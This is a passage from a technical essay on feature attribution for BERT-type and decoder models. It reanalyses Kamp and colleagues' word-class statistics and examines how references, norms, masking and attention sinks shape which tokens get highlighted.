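Kamp and colleagues show the percentages as bar charts, but the exact figures can be recovered from their significance tests. They used the chi-square test, which measures whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. If $a$ and $c$ are the numbers of stop words that two methods highlighted, $b$ and $d$ the numbers of other tokens, and $N$ the total, then

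$$\chi^2 = \frac{N\,(|ad - bc| - N/2)^2}{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$$

In the comparison of gradient × input with SHAP, entering 40 and 21 stop words, each out of 100 tokens, gives the published value of 7.642. The other published values for stop words and punctuation are also consistent with percentages having been entered as counts out of 100.

Kamp and colleagues compared each of the three methods in the first group with each of the three in the second and with the human annotators, once each for stop words, punctuation and parts of speech. Of these 36 comparisons, 25 were significant, while none of the comparisons within a group were. But the tests treated each method as if it had highlighted 100 tokens, when it had highlighted about 39,000. With the real counts, the gap between SHAP's 21% and the plain gradient's 14% would be highly significant, although both methods belong to the second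 group. Tokens from the same text are not independent, which reduces the effective sample size, but not enough to offset a sample almost 400 times as large. So the tests don't show that methods within a group behave alike. The evidence for two groups is the size of the gaps between them, which is considerable for stop words and punctuation.

The first group's 9 to 11% for punctuation is close to what random picks would give. Nearly every input contains two full stops, which make up 8.2% of the average input's 24.4 tokens. This is the base rate behind the ratios in the table. In their earlier paper on the same data, Kamp and colleagues give the average length as 21 tokens, which would make the base rate 9.5%. Counting commas would raise either figure a little, and allowing for missing full stops would lower it.

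The same seems to be true of stop words. Kamp and colleagues do not report how common they are in e-SNLI, but they made up 39% of the burrito review and 41% of the SQuAD sentences counted earlier. If e-SNLI is similar, the first group's 34 to 40% is again close to what random selection would give. The second group's strong tendency to skip full stops and function words would then need explaining more than any preference for them in the first group.

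### Nouns and determiners

Kamp and colleagues looked more closely at the plain gradient, which highlighted the most nouns, and gradient × input, which highlighted the fewest. They took the 1,963 two-word noun phrases with a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships", in which both methods, as well as LIME and SHAP, had highlighted at least one word. The plain gradient highlighted the noun in 1,951 of them, or 99%. Gradient × input highlighted the determiner in 899 of those 1,951, or 46%.

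They take this as evidence of a consistent preference for determiners. But 46% is close to the 50% expected by chance, and the preference looks even weaker given that gradient × input highlighted 60% of the words in these phrases, or 1.2 words per phrase. If the 899 cases include phrases in which it highlighted both words, it must have highlighted the noun in roughly three-quarters of the phrases, more often than the determiner. Gradient × input therefore shows no clear preference for determiners, although the plain gradient clearly favours nouns.

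A reader who saw only the gradient × input highlights might conclude that the model relied on "the" in hundreds of phrases where the plain gradient highlighted the noun.

### What the software computed

Kamp and colleagues computed their scores with a Python library introduced in *ferret* (2022). A detail of its code that has little to do with language may explain the two groups. For all of its gradient methods, ferret adds up the components of each token's gradient vector to get a single score. But for the plain gradient, it calls a function from Captum, another attribution library, which takes absolute values by default. The plain gradient's score is therefore an L1 norm, while the other three scores are sums in which positive and negative components can cancel.

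Among the gradient methods, this distinction exactly separates the groups. LIME and SHAP also produce signed scores, but they compute one number per token directly, so they have no components to cancel.

The documentation may show a later version of the code than Kamp and colleagues used (0.4.1), but their results support the same reading. They counted the peaks in each method's scores, first with all scores and then with only the positive ones. For the plain gradient, both counts averaged 4.58 per text, as expected if it had no negative scores. For gradient × input, the average fell from 6.83 to 3.51, and for unmultiplied integrated gradients, it fell from 7.30 to 3.47.

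The signs also affect which tokens reach the top four. A word that counts strongly against the predicted label can rank high under the plain gradient but low under a signed method, so another token takes its place. This may have happened with "eastwood".

Unmultiplied integrated gradients has a further problem. Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation describes multiplying by the difference between input and reference as an option, and ferret switches it off for this version. Without it, the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. Each token's score is instead the average gradient along the path, summed over its components. There is no obvious reason to care about this sum, which measures how the output would respond if the same small number were added to every component of the token's embedding.

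In BERT-type models the response may even be zero. Soon after looking up the embeddings, these models normalise each token's vector, which includes subtracting the mean of its components. Adding a constant $c$ to every component therefore changes nothing:

$$f(x_i + c\mathbf{1}) = f(x_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_{j=1}^{d} g_{ij} = 0$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and all other tokens stay the same. The equation holds at every point along the path, so the integral is also zero. If the software ran the embeddings through this normalisation, the scores of unmultiplied integrated gradients would consist entirely of rounding errors. Kamp and colleagues' results don't prove that this happened, but it would produce random-looking highlights.

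It can't explain the whole first group. Gradient × input and standard integrated gradients multiply each component by a different number before summing, so the total need not be zero. Their scores could still be noisy for other reasons. Reducing the vectors from all four gradient methods to scores with the same norm would test whether the groups remain.

The code also undermines a comparison with Ramnath and colleagues. Kamp and colleagues write that their 10% for punctuation replicates the earlier result for integrated gradients, and that the much higher share of stop words may be due to the task. But Ramnath and colleagues used the standard method with an L2 norm and a reference of zeros, while Kamp and colleagues used signed sums and, if the code was the same, padding tokens as the reference. The task, the reduction and the reference all differed, so any of them could explain the difference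 in stop words.

### Agreement on tokens and phrases

Two methods can highlight the same word classes without highlighting the same words. To measure agreement on the words themselves, Kamp and colleagues gave each token a relevance, the share of methods that highlighted it, and averaged this over all tokens that at least one method had highlighted. If two methods highlight $k$ tokens each and share $m$ of them, this comes to

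$$\text{agreement} = \frac{k}{2k - m}$$

The result is 0.5 if they share none and 1 if they share all. If they share two out of four, it is 0.67.

Agreement on tokens averaged 0.61 across all pairs of methods. Kamp and colleagues then divided the texts into phrases with a grammar tool and counted a phrase as highlighted if any of its tokens was. Agreement rose to 0.69, partly because a text has only about 15 phrases, so two random selections overlap more often. The researchers estimated chance agreement at 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. Agreement was therefore 0.07 above chance for tokens and 0.12 above chance for phrases, which suggests that the methods often highlight the same phrase but different words in it.

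The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the chance levels assume four highlighted tokens per text, while Kamp and colleagues let the number vary when they measured agreement. The more tokens two methods highlight, the more they will share by accident. The number was set by a procedure called dynamic k, which Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens had introduced a year earlier in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023). It treats the attribution scores as a curve along the text and highlights the peaks, which are tokens that score higher than both their neighbours and above the average for the text. This gave an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP and 7.3 for unmultiplied integrated gradients.

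The 2024 study includes a better baseline for chance agreement. Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores within each text, applied dynamic k again, and measured the agreement between the original and shuffled versions. Across the six methods, this agreement averaged 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. Agreement between the methods exceeds these baselines by about 0.03 for both tokens and phrases, so phrases no longer have a special advantage.

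Two methods did worse, agreeing with the other methods on tokens about as much as with their own shuffled scores. Gradient × input had an agreement of 0.56 to 0.60 with the other methods and 0.59 with its shuffled scores. Unmultiplied integrated gradients had 0.58 to 0.59 with the other methods and 0.60 with its shuffled scores. Kamp and colleagues call both methods unreliable.

This standard is slightly too strict for them because it compares two sets of scores that both have many peaks, and the other methods have fewer. Random sets of 7.3 and 4.5 tokens in a text of average length would have an agreement of about 0.57, so 0.58 is still hardly better than chance.

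Random scores would also produce about as many peaks as these two methods had. In a series of independent random numbers, the middle one of any three is the largest a third of the time, and the largest of three lies above the median seven times out of eight. With 22.4 tokens that have neighbours on both sides, this gives

$$22.4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{7}{8} \approx 6.5$$

Gradient × input averaged 6.8 peaks, and unmultiplied integrated gradients averaged 7.3. Close agreement with this figure gives little reason to treat each peak as a signal, though it doesn't prove that the scores are noise.

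It also casts doubt on whether dynamic k reconciles the methods. Kamp and colleagues reported in 2023 that dynamic k mainly helped these same two methods, but it raised their agreement by only 0.02 and 0.01 compared with a fixed k of 4. The extra highlights alone would raise chance agreement between unmultiplied integrated gradients and SHAP by about as much or more, from 0.54 to 0.57.

In 2024, they found that calculating the threshold from positive scores alone worked better. The number of highlights fell to between 3.3 and 4.6, and every method agreed with each of the others at least as much as with its own shuffled scores. Agreement for gradient × input and unmultiplied integrated gradients was still at most 0.58 on tokens, compared with 0.55 for shuffled scores, while LIME and SHAP reached 0.81 with each other.

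Near-random selection would also explain why the methods in the first group have similar word-class profiles but agree poorly even with one another. Two random samples of words from the same text would have similar shares of nouns and determiners but would rarely contain the same words.

### Whether the majority is more faithful

Kamp and colleagues cautiously argue that agreement between attribution methods can serve as a proxy for faithfulness. In science, a result is more likely to be correct if different procedures confirm it. If one method disagrees with most of the others, the majority could be wrong, but the outlier is more likely to be. On this basis, they speculate that gradient × input and unmultiplied integrated gradients were among the less faithful methods in their study.

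The argument from agreement works only if the methods fail independently, and LIME and SHAP, the pair that agree best, do not. Both hide tokens. In ferret, LIME replaces them with a mask token, and Partition SHAP also uses a text masker. If the model responds strangely to masked text, that response will affect both methods' results.

Methods may share errors in practice too. Neely and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Camburu and colleagues, which found that LIME and SHAP both tended to give the top rank to a token that contributed nothing. Methods can also agree simply because their algorithms are similar, so Neely and colleagues left pairs such as integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP, a SHAP approximation built on integrated gradients, out of their averages. For DistilBERT on SNLI, the dataset on which e-SNLI is based, Grad-SHAP agreed more closely with integrated gradients (τ = 0.39) than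 with Deep-SHAP (τ = 0.09), although Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP are both supposed to approximate the same Shapley values.

The plain gradient provides better evidence because it doesn't hide any tokens. With the original version of dynamic k, its agreement with the other methods ranged from 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.56 for its own shuffled scores. This gives the second group some independent support, but much of the agreement could come from a shared preference for content words. Suppose that 40% of the tokens are stop words and 8% are punctuation marks, which leaves about 12.7 content words in an average text. Two methods that each picked four of these at random would share 1.26 on average, for an agreement of about 0.59, which is above the 0.56 expected by chance even though their choices contain no information about the model.

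LIME and SHAP agree far more than that, so they must share more than a tendency to highlight content words. But the example shows why methods with similar word-class profiles also tend to agree closely, and why neither the similarity nor the agreement is enough to establish faithfulness. Tests on random labels can check whether a method highlights content words even when the model has learned nothing useful about them.

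Neely and colleagues reject agreement between attribution methods as a test of faithfulness. Jain and Wallace (2019) had argued that attention weights must correlate with other attribution methods to count as faithful explanations. Neely and colleagues reply that those other methods barely correlate with one another on DistilBERT, so they provide no standard for judging attention. They also doubt that a single ideal ranking of words exists. If two words together make a contradiction, such as "sitting" in one sentence and "standing" in the other, it isn't obvious which should rank first.

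The second objection, that several faithful rankings may exist, is weaker in extreme cases. If a method's highlights overlap with other methods' no more than shuffled scores do, it needs other evidence in its favour. Such evidence could exist, because a method that avoids a flaw shared by most others will disagree with them.

Developers can also raise agreement on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers control, during training, how much a model's explanations disagree. This may be useful to people who are tired of conflicting highlights. But high agreement may then have been a training target, in which case anyone treating it as a sign of faithfulness would need separate evidence.

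### Full stops as signs of a nearby signal

Kamp and colleagues' phrase results are also relevant to their suggestion that a highlighted full stop may mark a signal nearby. If it does, the method would have captured, in their terms, locality information but not lexical information about the word itself.

If the hypothesis is right, methods that fail to highlight the right word should still highlight the right phrase. With the original dynamic k, gradient × input and unmultiplied integrated gradients did no better on phrases than on tokens. Their agreement with other methods was 0.64 to 0.69, and their agreement with their own shuffled scores was 0.68 to 0.69. Results were slightly better with the version based on positive scores. Unmultiplied integrated gradients reached 0.61 to 0.64 on phrases, against a shuffled level of 0.59, and gradient × input reached 0.60 to 0.65, against 0.60. On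 tokens, neither exceeded its shuffled level by more than 0.03. These results are consistent with a small locality effect.

The phrase results are no test for full stops, because the grammar tool ignores punctuation and Kamp and colleagues treated each mark as its own phrase. A method that highlighted the full stop after "ships" got no credit for coming close to "the ships". They acknowledge that this choice may have affected their results and that separating the two kinds of information needs more research.

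A direct test would check whether full stops enter the top four more often when the word before them is important by some independent measure. It would also need to compare full stops with other tokens equally close to that word, since a method that blurs locations should spread its scores in both directions. Until someone finds such a pattern, the base rate is a simpler explanation. About one token in twelve is a full stop, so methods that select almost at random will highlight full stops about that often.

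## How the arithmetic of a method can favour certain tokens

Some of the disagreement between methods follows from their formulas. To produce a score, the software may multiply a gradient by an embedding, compare the text with a reference input, reduce hundreds of numbers to one, hide some of the words, or rejoin words that were split into tokens. Each of these steps can change which tokens score highest, as a few lines of algebra can prove. There are far fewer measurements of how much the steps change which classes of words readers see highlighted.

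### The size of the embedding

Gradient × input can be written as a product of lengths:

$$s_i = g_i \cdot x_i = \lVert g_i \rVert \, \lVert x_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. If everything else is equal, the token with the longer embedding scores higher. Standard integrated gradients has a similar factor, with $x_i - b_i$ in place of $x_i$. Two further methods, ε-LRP and DeepLIFT, can share the effect. Xplique's *Gradient ⊙ Input*, a page of software documentation, reports a proof by Ancona and colleagues that both give the same scores as gradient × input if the reference is zero and the network has no bias terms.

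Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that training tends to leave unimportant words with short embeddings, but gave no measurements. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured a related quantity in BERT, the length of the vectors that the attention heads produce from each token. Rarer words tended to have longer vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between rarity and length (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was still 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas.

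If the input embeddings follow the same pattern, multiplying by them should lower the ranking of function words and punctuation. Kamp and colleagues found the reverse. Stop words made up 40% of the tokens highlighted by gradient × input and 14% of those highlighted by the plain gradient, which skips the multiplication. Embedding size therefore doesn't explain the stop words in the gradient × input highlights. Something else, possibly noise, must have outweighed its effect.

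In BERT, size also works less directly than the formula suggests. The model adds a position vector $p_i$ to each word's embedding and then normalises the sum, $z_i = x_i + p_i$, which removes its length. (Here $p_i$ includes the vector that marks which sentence the token belongs to.) Stretching $z_i$ by a factor $c > 0$ leaves the output practically unchanged, so

$$f(c z_i) = f(z_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_i \cdot z_i = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad g_i \cdot x_i = -\,g_i \cdot p_i$$

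A word's gradient × input is then the score of its own position vector with the sign reversed. It measures the effect of strengthening the word relative to its position, which is probably not what most readers have in mind. Normalisation also makes the gradient inversely proportional to the length of $z_i$, so halving the length doubles the gradient. The plain gradient should therefore give higher scores to short vectors, and so perhaps to function words, but Kamp and colleagues' results again show the opposite. Both relations hold only if the software feeds in the word embeddings before the normalisation.

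Multiplication can also reverse the sign of a token's score. In a seven-token example in the *ferret* paper, integrated gradients without multiplication gave the second token the highest score, 0.10. The standard version, with multiplication, gave that token −0.15 and the other six tokens negative scores too.

### The reference input

A toy model takes one number per token and adds the numbers up, $f = x_1 + x_2$. In the text "great.", the word "great" has the value 2 and the full stop has the value 0.5.

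| | "great" | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, reference 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients, reference 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference 2 | 0 | −1.5 |

Every row is correct. The last row compares the text with an input in which both tokens have the value 2, and only the full stop differs from that input. Software that highlights the token with the largest absolute score would mark the full stop, although "great" adds four times as much to the output.

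In any model, a token whose embedding equals the reference scores exactly zero, because $x_i - b_i = 0$, no matter how much the model relies on it. Researchers use this to keep special tokens out of the results. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) leaves CLS, SEP and the padding tokens unchanged in the reference so that their scores stay at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the start and end markers in the reference for their translation model. We therefore can't infer from a zero for CLS in such a study whether the model used it. ferret's code keeps the opening CLS and the final SEP but replaces everything between them with padding. In a sentence pair, the middle SEP can therefore get a nonzero score, but the final one can't.

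For the words themselves, the most common reference inputs are zeros, padding tokens and mask tokens. Zero is the default in Captum. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended it because, if unimportant words have short embeddings, a vector of length zero represents a completely unimportant word. They conceded that it isn't a valid input to a text model. It also isn't neutral in BERT, because normalisation scales the remaining position vector up to the usual length before it reaches the first layer. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) reports that integrated gradients showed no discernible pattern in one of its examples and speculates that a zero reference doesn't suit word embeddings.

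A zero reference should lower the scores of stop words if their embeddings are short. This may partly explain why Ramnath and colleagues, who used a zero reference, found fewer highlighted stop words than Kamp and colleagues. A proper test would change only the reference and recount the word classes.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues against using the padding token as the reference. Training never adjusts its embedding, the paper says, so it could happen to lie closer to some words than to others, and the closer words would score low just because of that. BERT's mask token, by contrast, is trained to stand for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also prefers the mask token, but for the opposite reason, that training may well have changed the padding embedding. As evidence, it reports a model's output for text made up only of reference tokens, which was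 0.07 for 100 mask tokens and 1.12 for 100 padding tokens. With a single token, the outputs were about the same (1.36 for mask and 1.40 for padding), so the mask token's advantage depends on the length of the text.

A reference input with an output near zero is convenient because the attribution scores then add up to roughly the model's whole output for the input being explained, but such a reference isn't necessarily neutral. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that one could imperceptibly alter a picture of a microscope until the model's output for "elephant" was zero. If this picture were the reference, its own features would affect the attributions.

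*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) describes the padding embedding as the usual reference. Bastings and colleagues varied the reference and two other settings to produce eight versions of integrated gradients, then compared their precision on planted shortcuts. Choosing a reference is harder for today's chatbots than for BERT. Models that predict the next token normally have no mask token, and, as *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out, they never learned to treat zeros or padding as the absence of information.

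*Sequential Integrated Gradients* also replaces only one word at a time with the mask token and leaves the rest of the text alone. Completeness then fixes the result. The components of word *i* must add up to

$$f(x) - f(x_{i \to \text{mask}})$$

which is occlusion with a mask token. Apart from rounding and any later rescaling, such scores must have the same word-class profile as occlusion, even though the method belongs to the gradient family.

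### Signed sums and norms

Suppose integrated gradients gives one token the components 3 and −3 and another token the components 1 and 0.5. The second token scores higher if the components are summed (1.5 against 0), but the first scores higher if the L2 norm is used (4.2 against 1.1). *Discretized Integrated Gradients* defines a word's score as the sum, but the published counts of word classes include both kinds of score.

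The sum has the better claim to be a contribution, because completeness holds only for sums. A norm counts opposing components as importance even when their effects on the output cancel. But sums can be fragile. BERT's embeddings have 768 components, and if their signs were random, the absolute value of the sum would average only

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{768}} \approx 3.6\%$$

of the L1 norm. The score would be a small remainder of large opposing terms, so slight errors in approximating the integral could reorder the tokens. Real gradients don't have random signs, and a small remainder can still be the right answer.

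This algebra does not favour nouns or full stops. Cancellation makes rankings noisier, which brings the mix of highlighted word classes closer to the mix in the text. That could explain the near-random word-class profiles of the three signed gradient methods in Kamp and colleagues' study, but this is a conjecture.

### What replaces a hidden word

Methods that hide words must either replace them or delete them. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) recommends replacements that fit the context and keep the text natural. In its example, the model has to list the interests of Dave, a lawyer from Palm Coast, Florida, and the suggested replacements are "Sarah" for "Dave", "doctor" for "lawyer" and "Her" for "His". The score for "Dave" then measures the effect of using that name instead of "Sarah". If the model treats the two names alike, "Dave" scores zero, even if deleting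 the name would change the answer.

When LIME and SHAP hide words with mask tokens, they could favour content words even if the model uses determiners in the normal way. BERT was trained to predict masked words, and a masked "the" is usually easy to predict, so hiding it removes little information, while a masked noun is harder to recover. This too is a conjecture, though it fits the low share of stop words that Kamp and colleagues found for both methods.

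Because SHAP's original definition uses expected outputs for partial texts, it can give credit to words that the model doesn't use at all. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two studies showing that this can produce large scores for irrelevant features. For a simple case, let the output be $x_1$, and let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, with both 0 or both 1 equally often. If both are 1, then

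$$f(\varnothing) = \tfrac12, \quad f(\{1\}) = f(\{2\}) = f(\{1,2\}) = 1, \quad \phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac14$$

The model doesn't use $x_2$, but $x_2$ receives half the attribution because it reveals $x_1$. A determiner or comma that reliably accompanies an informative word could receive a score in the same way. Software that inserts mask tokens, such as ferret, doesn't calculate these expectations, so it avoids this particular problem.

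LIME's scores are also noisier when it uses fewer partial texts. If it hides each word half the time and weights all $m$ partial texts equally, the standard error of a word's score is roughly $2\sigma/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the part of the output that the scores don't explain. With the 1,000 partial texts that Lai and colleagues used, this is about $0.06\sigma$. In a Yelp review of average length, 135 tokens, if no word had any real effect, the largest score would typically be 2.8 standard errors, or about $0.18\sigma$. Words with no effect can therefore easily rank above words whose real effects are smaller than this.

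### Words split into pieces

If a method scores "un" at 0.3, "##loading" at 0.3 and "ships" at 0.4, adding the scores of a word's pieces ranks "unloading" first, with 0.6. Averaging those scores, or keeping only the first piece's score, ranks "ships" first. Kamp and colleagues left the pieces separate, so one word can fill two of the top four places.

Adding the scores of a word's pieces preserves completeness, unlike averaging them. But when scores are positive, adding favours long, rare words, which are often split into several tokens, over punctuation marks and common function words, which are nearly always single tokens. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found that BERT split about 8% of the words in the data they used to test individual attention heads. They added the attention going to a word's pieces and averaged the attention coming from them, so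 that the weights from each word still summed to 1. With so few split words, the choice between adding and averaging is unlikely to explain gaps as large as the one between 14% and 40% for stop words, though it could matter more in text full of names or technical terms.

### Attention to separators and punctuation

Attention weights favour tokens with little content more than any other common score does. Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 passages of up to 128 tokens and recorded the weights of all 144 attention heads. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separator token, SEP. An even spread would have given the two separators in a passage about 1/64 of it. Heads in the early layers often attended to CLS, and heads in the last layers often attended to full stops and commas.

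Clark and colleagues speculated that attention to SEP was a "no-op", an instruction that does nothing, used when a head's function doesn't apply to the current word. One head in layer 8, for example, links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head most words other than nouns attend to SEP. The weights from each position have to add up to 1, so a head with no relevant word to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. Clark and colleagues thought this more likely than the separators storing information about the passage for other heads to use. A token that gathers information about a passage should attend to the passage, but more than 90% of the attention from SEP went to the separators themselves.

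To test the idea, they calculated how BERT's training loss would respond to a small change in each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, the gradients for attention to SEP were very small, so slightly more or less attention to it would hardly change the loss. But a gradient measures only the effect of small changes. In the one-variable network of Sundararajan and colleagues, the gradient was zero at a point where the output depended entirely on the input. Removing attention to SEP altogether could therefore still have a large effect.

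Kobayashi and colleagues found a more direct reason why these large weights have little effect. In the attention formula, each weight multiplies a transformed vector, so the size of what a token contributes is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, t(x_i) \rVert = a_{ij}\, \lVert t(x_i) \rVert$$

The lengths $\lVert t(x_i) \rVert$ vary a lot. In one head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so a weight of 0.6 on the shortest vector contributes less than a weight of 0.05 on the longest. On 992 of Clark and colleagues' passages, tokens with larger weights tended to have shorter vectors. The rank correlation was −0.69 for SEP, −0.34 for CLS, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. The contributions of special tokens and punctuation were generally small, which supports the no-op interpretation for SEP. For punctuation the correlation is weak, so individual commas may well contribute more.

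Kobayashi and colleagues also found that attention weights barely correlated with word frequency (a rank correlation of 0.06). BERT reduced the influence of common words through the lengths of their vectors, which attention maps leave out. Taking these lengths into account also gave more accurate word alignments for a German–English translation model.

Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, used a different correction, which builds on a proof by Brunner and colleagues. Suppose two tokens have identical value vectors, the vectors that an attention head averages. Weights of 0.7 and 0.1 then produce exactly the same output as 0.4 and 0.4, and nothing in the output can reveal which pair the head used. In general, one can split the matrix of attention weights $A$ into two parts,

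$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad A^{\parallel} V = 0$$

where the rows of $V$ are the value vectors. The part $A^{\parallel}$ has no effect on the head's output, and what remains, $A^{\perp}$, is the *effective attention*. In the example with two tokens it is 0.4 and 0.4. Some effective weights can be negative.

Sun and Marasović trained BERT on five tasks and sorted its attention maps by their visual pattern. Vertical stripes mean many tokens attend to a single token, usually a separator, while blocks mean the tokens within a sentence attend to each other.

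| Share of attention maps (%) | Vertical, standard | Vertical, effective | Block, standard | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (inference) | 27.9 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 32.6 |
| MRPC (paraphrase) | 31.8 | 13.0 | 3.4 | 25.5 |
| QNLI (question answering) | 27.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 29.3 |
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 17.6 | 14.6 | 38.5 | 33.8 |
| STS-B (sentence similarity) | 35.5 | 13.6 | 4.0 | 36.0 |

The figures are uncertain for two reasons. A neural network sorted the maps after training on 400 hand-labelled maps of BERT's standard attention, so it may be less accurate on effective attention. The published percentages for standard attention on RTE and QNLI are also identical for four of the five patterns, so one row may contain a copying error.

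A more direct measurement gave a similar result. Sun and Marasović found that, for attention from CLS in the final layer, effective attention gave less weight to SEP and punctuation and more to nouns, verbs and pronouns on every task except SST-2. These figures have their own bias, because each is the highest weight among all tokens of a type. A text usually has more nouns than separators, so the maximum for nouns is more likely to be high.

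CLS itself kept its weight under effective attention, whereas Kobayashi and colleagues found that it contributed little. The two corrections can disagree because effective attention removes only what cancels exactly, so a token with a very short but non-zero vector can keep its full weight. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, so there is usually nothing to remove unless a text has more than 64 tokens, including any padding. Standard and effective attention would normally be identical for the 24-token sentence pairs of Kamp and colleagues.

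### Attention sinks

In decoder-only models, the first token, rather than SEP, draws much of the attention. Xiao and colleagues named such tokens attention sinks in 2023. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites measurements by Qiu and colleagues of a 15-billion-parameter model, which sent 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average and 83% in one layer. Averaging these weights to get attributions would rank the first token highest for almost any prompt. That token is normally a start marker, but if there is no marker, it is whatever word comes first.

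The architecture makes the first token a convenient place for unneeded attention. In a decoder-only model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that attention therefore never mixes other tokens into the first one, while all later tokens can attend to it.

Sinks also occur elsewhere. *Surgery* (2026) defines a sink as the token that gets the most attention from the others, at any position, and shows that its strength varies between heads. In an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, the sink was strong in the first head of layer 32 and weak in the first head of layer 1. In diffusion language models, which write a text by repeatedly revising all of it, the sink moves between revisions and is often a mask token or white space. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that the moving sink always had the smallest vector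 norm, much like the separators that Kobayashi and colleagues studied.

The clearest link to word classes comes from the translation model NLLB-200. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the model's attention sinks depend on token type rather than position. The sinks are language tags and punctuation marks, and the punctuation marks attract attention in proportion to their frequency in the training text. A highlighted comma in this model's attention map may therefore mainly reflect how common commas are.

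A sink can have little content and still be necessary. Xiao and colleagues found that a model processing a long stream of text collapses when the software drops the first few tokens from the model's memory. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* suggests that sinks slow down over-smoothing, in which repeated mixing makes the vectors of different tokens increasingly alike. *BOS Summary* (2026), which concerns models that read both images and text, mentions recent work arguing that the sink holds global information that influences what the model writes.

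*Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) gives a small example in which attention sinks serve a function. A model with two attention layers reads a list such as 7, 3, SEP, 4, 6 and has to average the numbers after the separator. Each number $x$ has the embedding $(x, -1)$, and the separator has $(0, -s)$, where $s$ is very large. The first layer computes attention from dot products. The dot product of a number and the separator is $s$, which is far larger than that of any two numbers. So 4 and 6 put almost all their attention on the separator, while 7 and 3 can't, because they come before it. The layer then copies $s$ into the second component of 4 and 6, which marks them. In the second layer, the last token attends equally to all marked numbers and returns their average, 5.

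The separator contributes nothing to the sum, but the model needs it to identify which numbers to add. Zhang and colleagues call the mechanism "catch, tag, and release" and present their theorem as proof that averaging requires it. But the theorem as stated only gives one set of weights for which the mechanism works and doesn't rule out other solutions.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism in a real model, Phi-3 Medium, using three compression methods to set half of its weights to zero. One method, OATS, preserved the sinks in the heads they examined, while the other two lost some. Without examples in the prompt, all three compressed models did about equally well on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The OATS model's lead grew as the number of examples rose to five, which fits the idea that sinks help a model keep the examples separate. But the compression methods differ in more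 than their effect on sinks, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

Zhang and colleagues think the no-op explanation is right for the sink at the first token and theirs applies to sinks later in a text. If so, a large weight on a full stop in the middle of a prompt could mean either that the head is idle or that the model is marking where a sentence ends. We can't tell which from the weight alone, or whether the full stop holds stored information.

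Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, get around the problem by learning which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, scores each part of a prompt as

$$s_i = \sum_{l} \sum_{h} \theta_{lh}\, a^{(lh)}_i$$

where $a^{(lh)}_i$ is the attention that the generated text pays to part *i* in head *h* of layer *l*. To find the coefficients $\theta_{lh}$, they delete random parts of many training prompts, record how the probability of the model's answer changes, and choose the coefficients that best predict these changes. After that, a new prompt needs no deletions.

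Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a question about a player's shortest field goal in an American football game to show why this helps. In Phi-3.5-mini, one head in layer 19 attended strongly to the lengths of the three field goals, 27, 21 and 25 yards. Two other heads attended to apparently unrelated parts of the report, but a plain average would count all three heads equally. They found that AT2 did about as well as methods that make many deletions for each prompt, even where plain averages were quite inaccurate.

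A head that mostly attends to a sink should get a coefficient near zero, because its weights don't predict the effect of deleting tokens. But AT2 has only one coefficient per head, so it can't account for a head that attends to a relevant word in one sentence and is idle in the next. It also learns from deletions, so if the model reacts oddly to incomplete text, that will affect the coefficients.

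### Limits on what additive scores can reveal

Even with a good reference, no sampling noise and whole words, some information about a model can't be recovered from its attribution scores. Bilodeau and colleagues proved this for methods that are complete and linear, which include integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear means that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

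Suppose someone wants to know whether the output changes when one feature moves slightly from its current value. They look at the attribution scores and apply some rule to answer yes or no. Let sensitivity be the rule's lowest probability of a correct yes across all models for which yes is right, and specificity the same for no. Then, for any rule whatsoever,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

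A coin flip, with one half for each, already reaches 1.

If a model has a single feature, with a reference value of 0 and an input value of 2, completeness forces the score to be $f(2) - f(0)$. Two models can have the same values at 0 and 2 even if one is flat around 2 and the other is steep. Both then get the same score, so no rule can use the score to tell them apart. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for every input and every score, as long as the models considered are flexible enough, as neural networks are. The result does not apply to linear models, because their scores are enough to determine how they respond to changes in the input.

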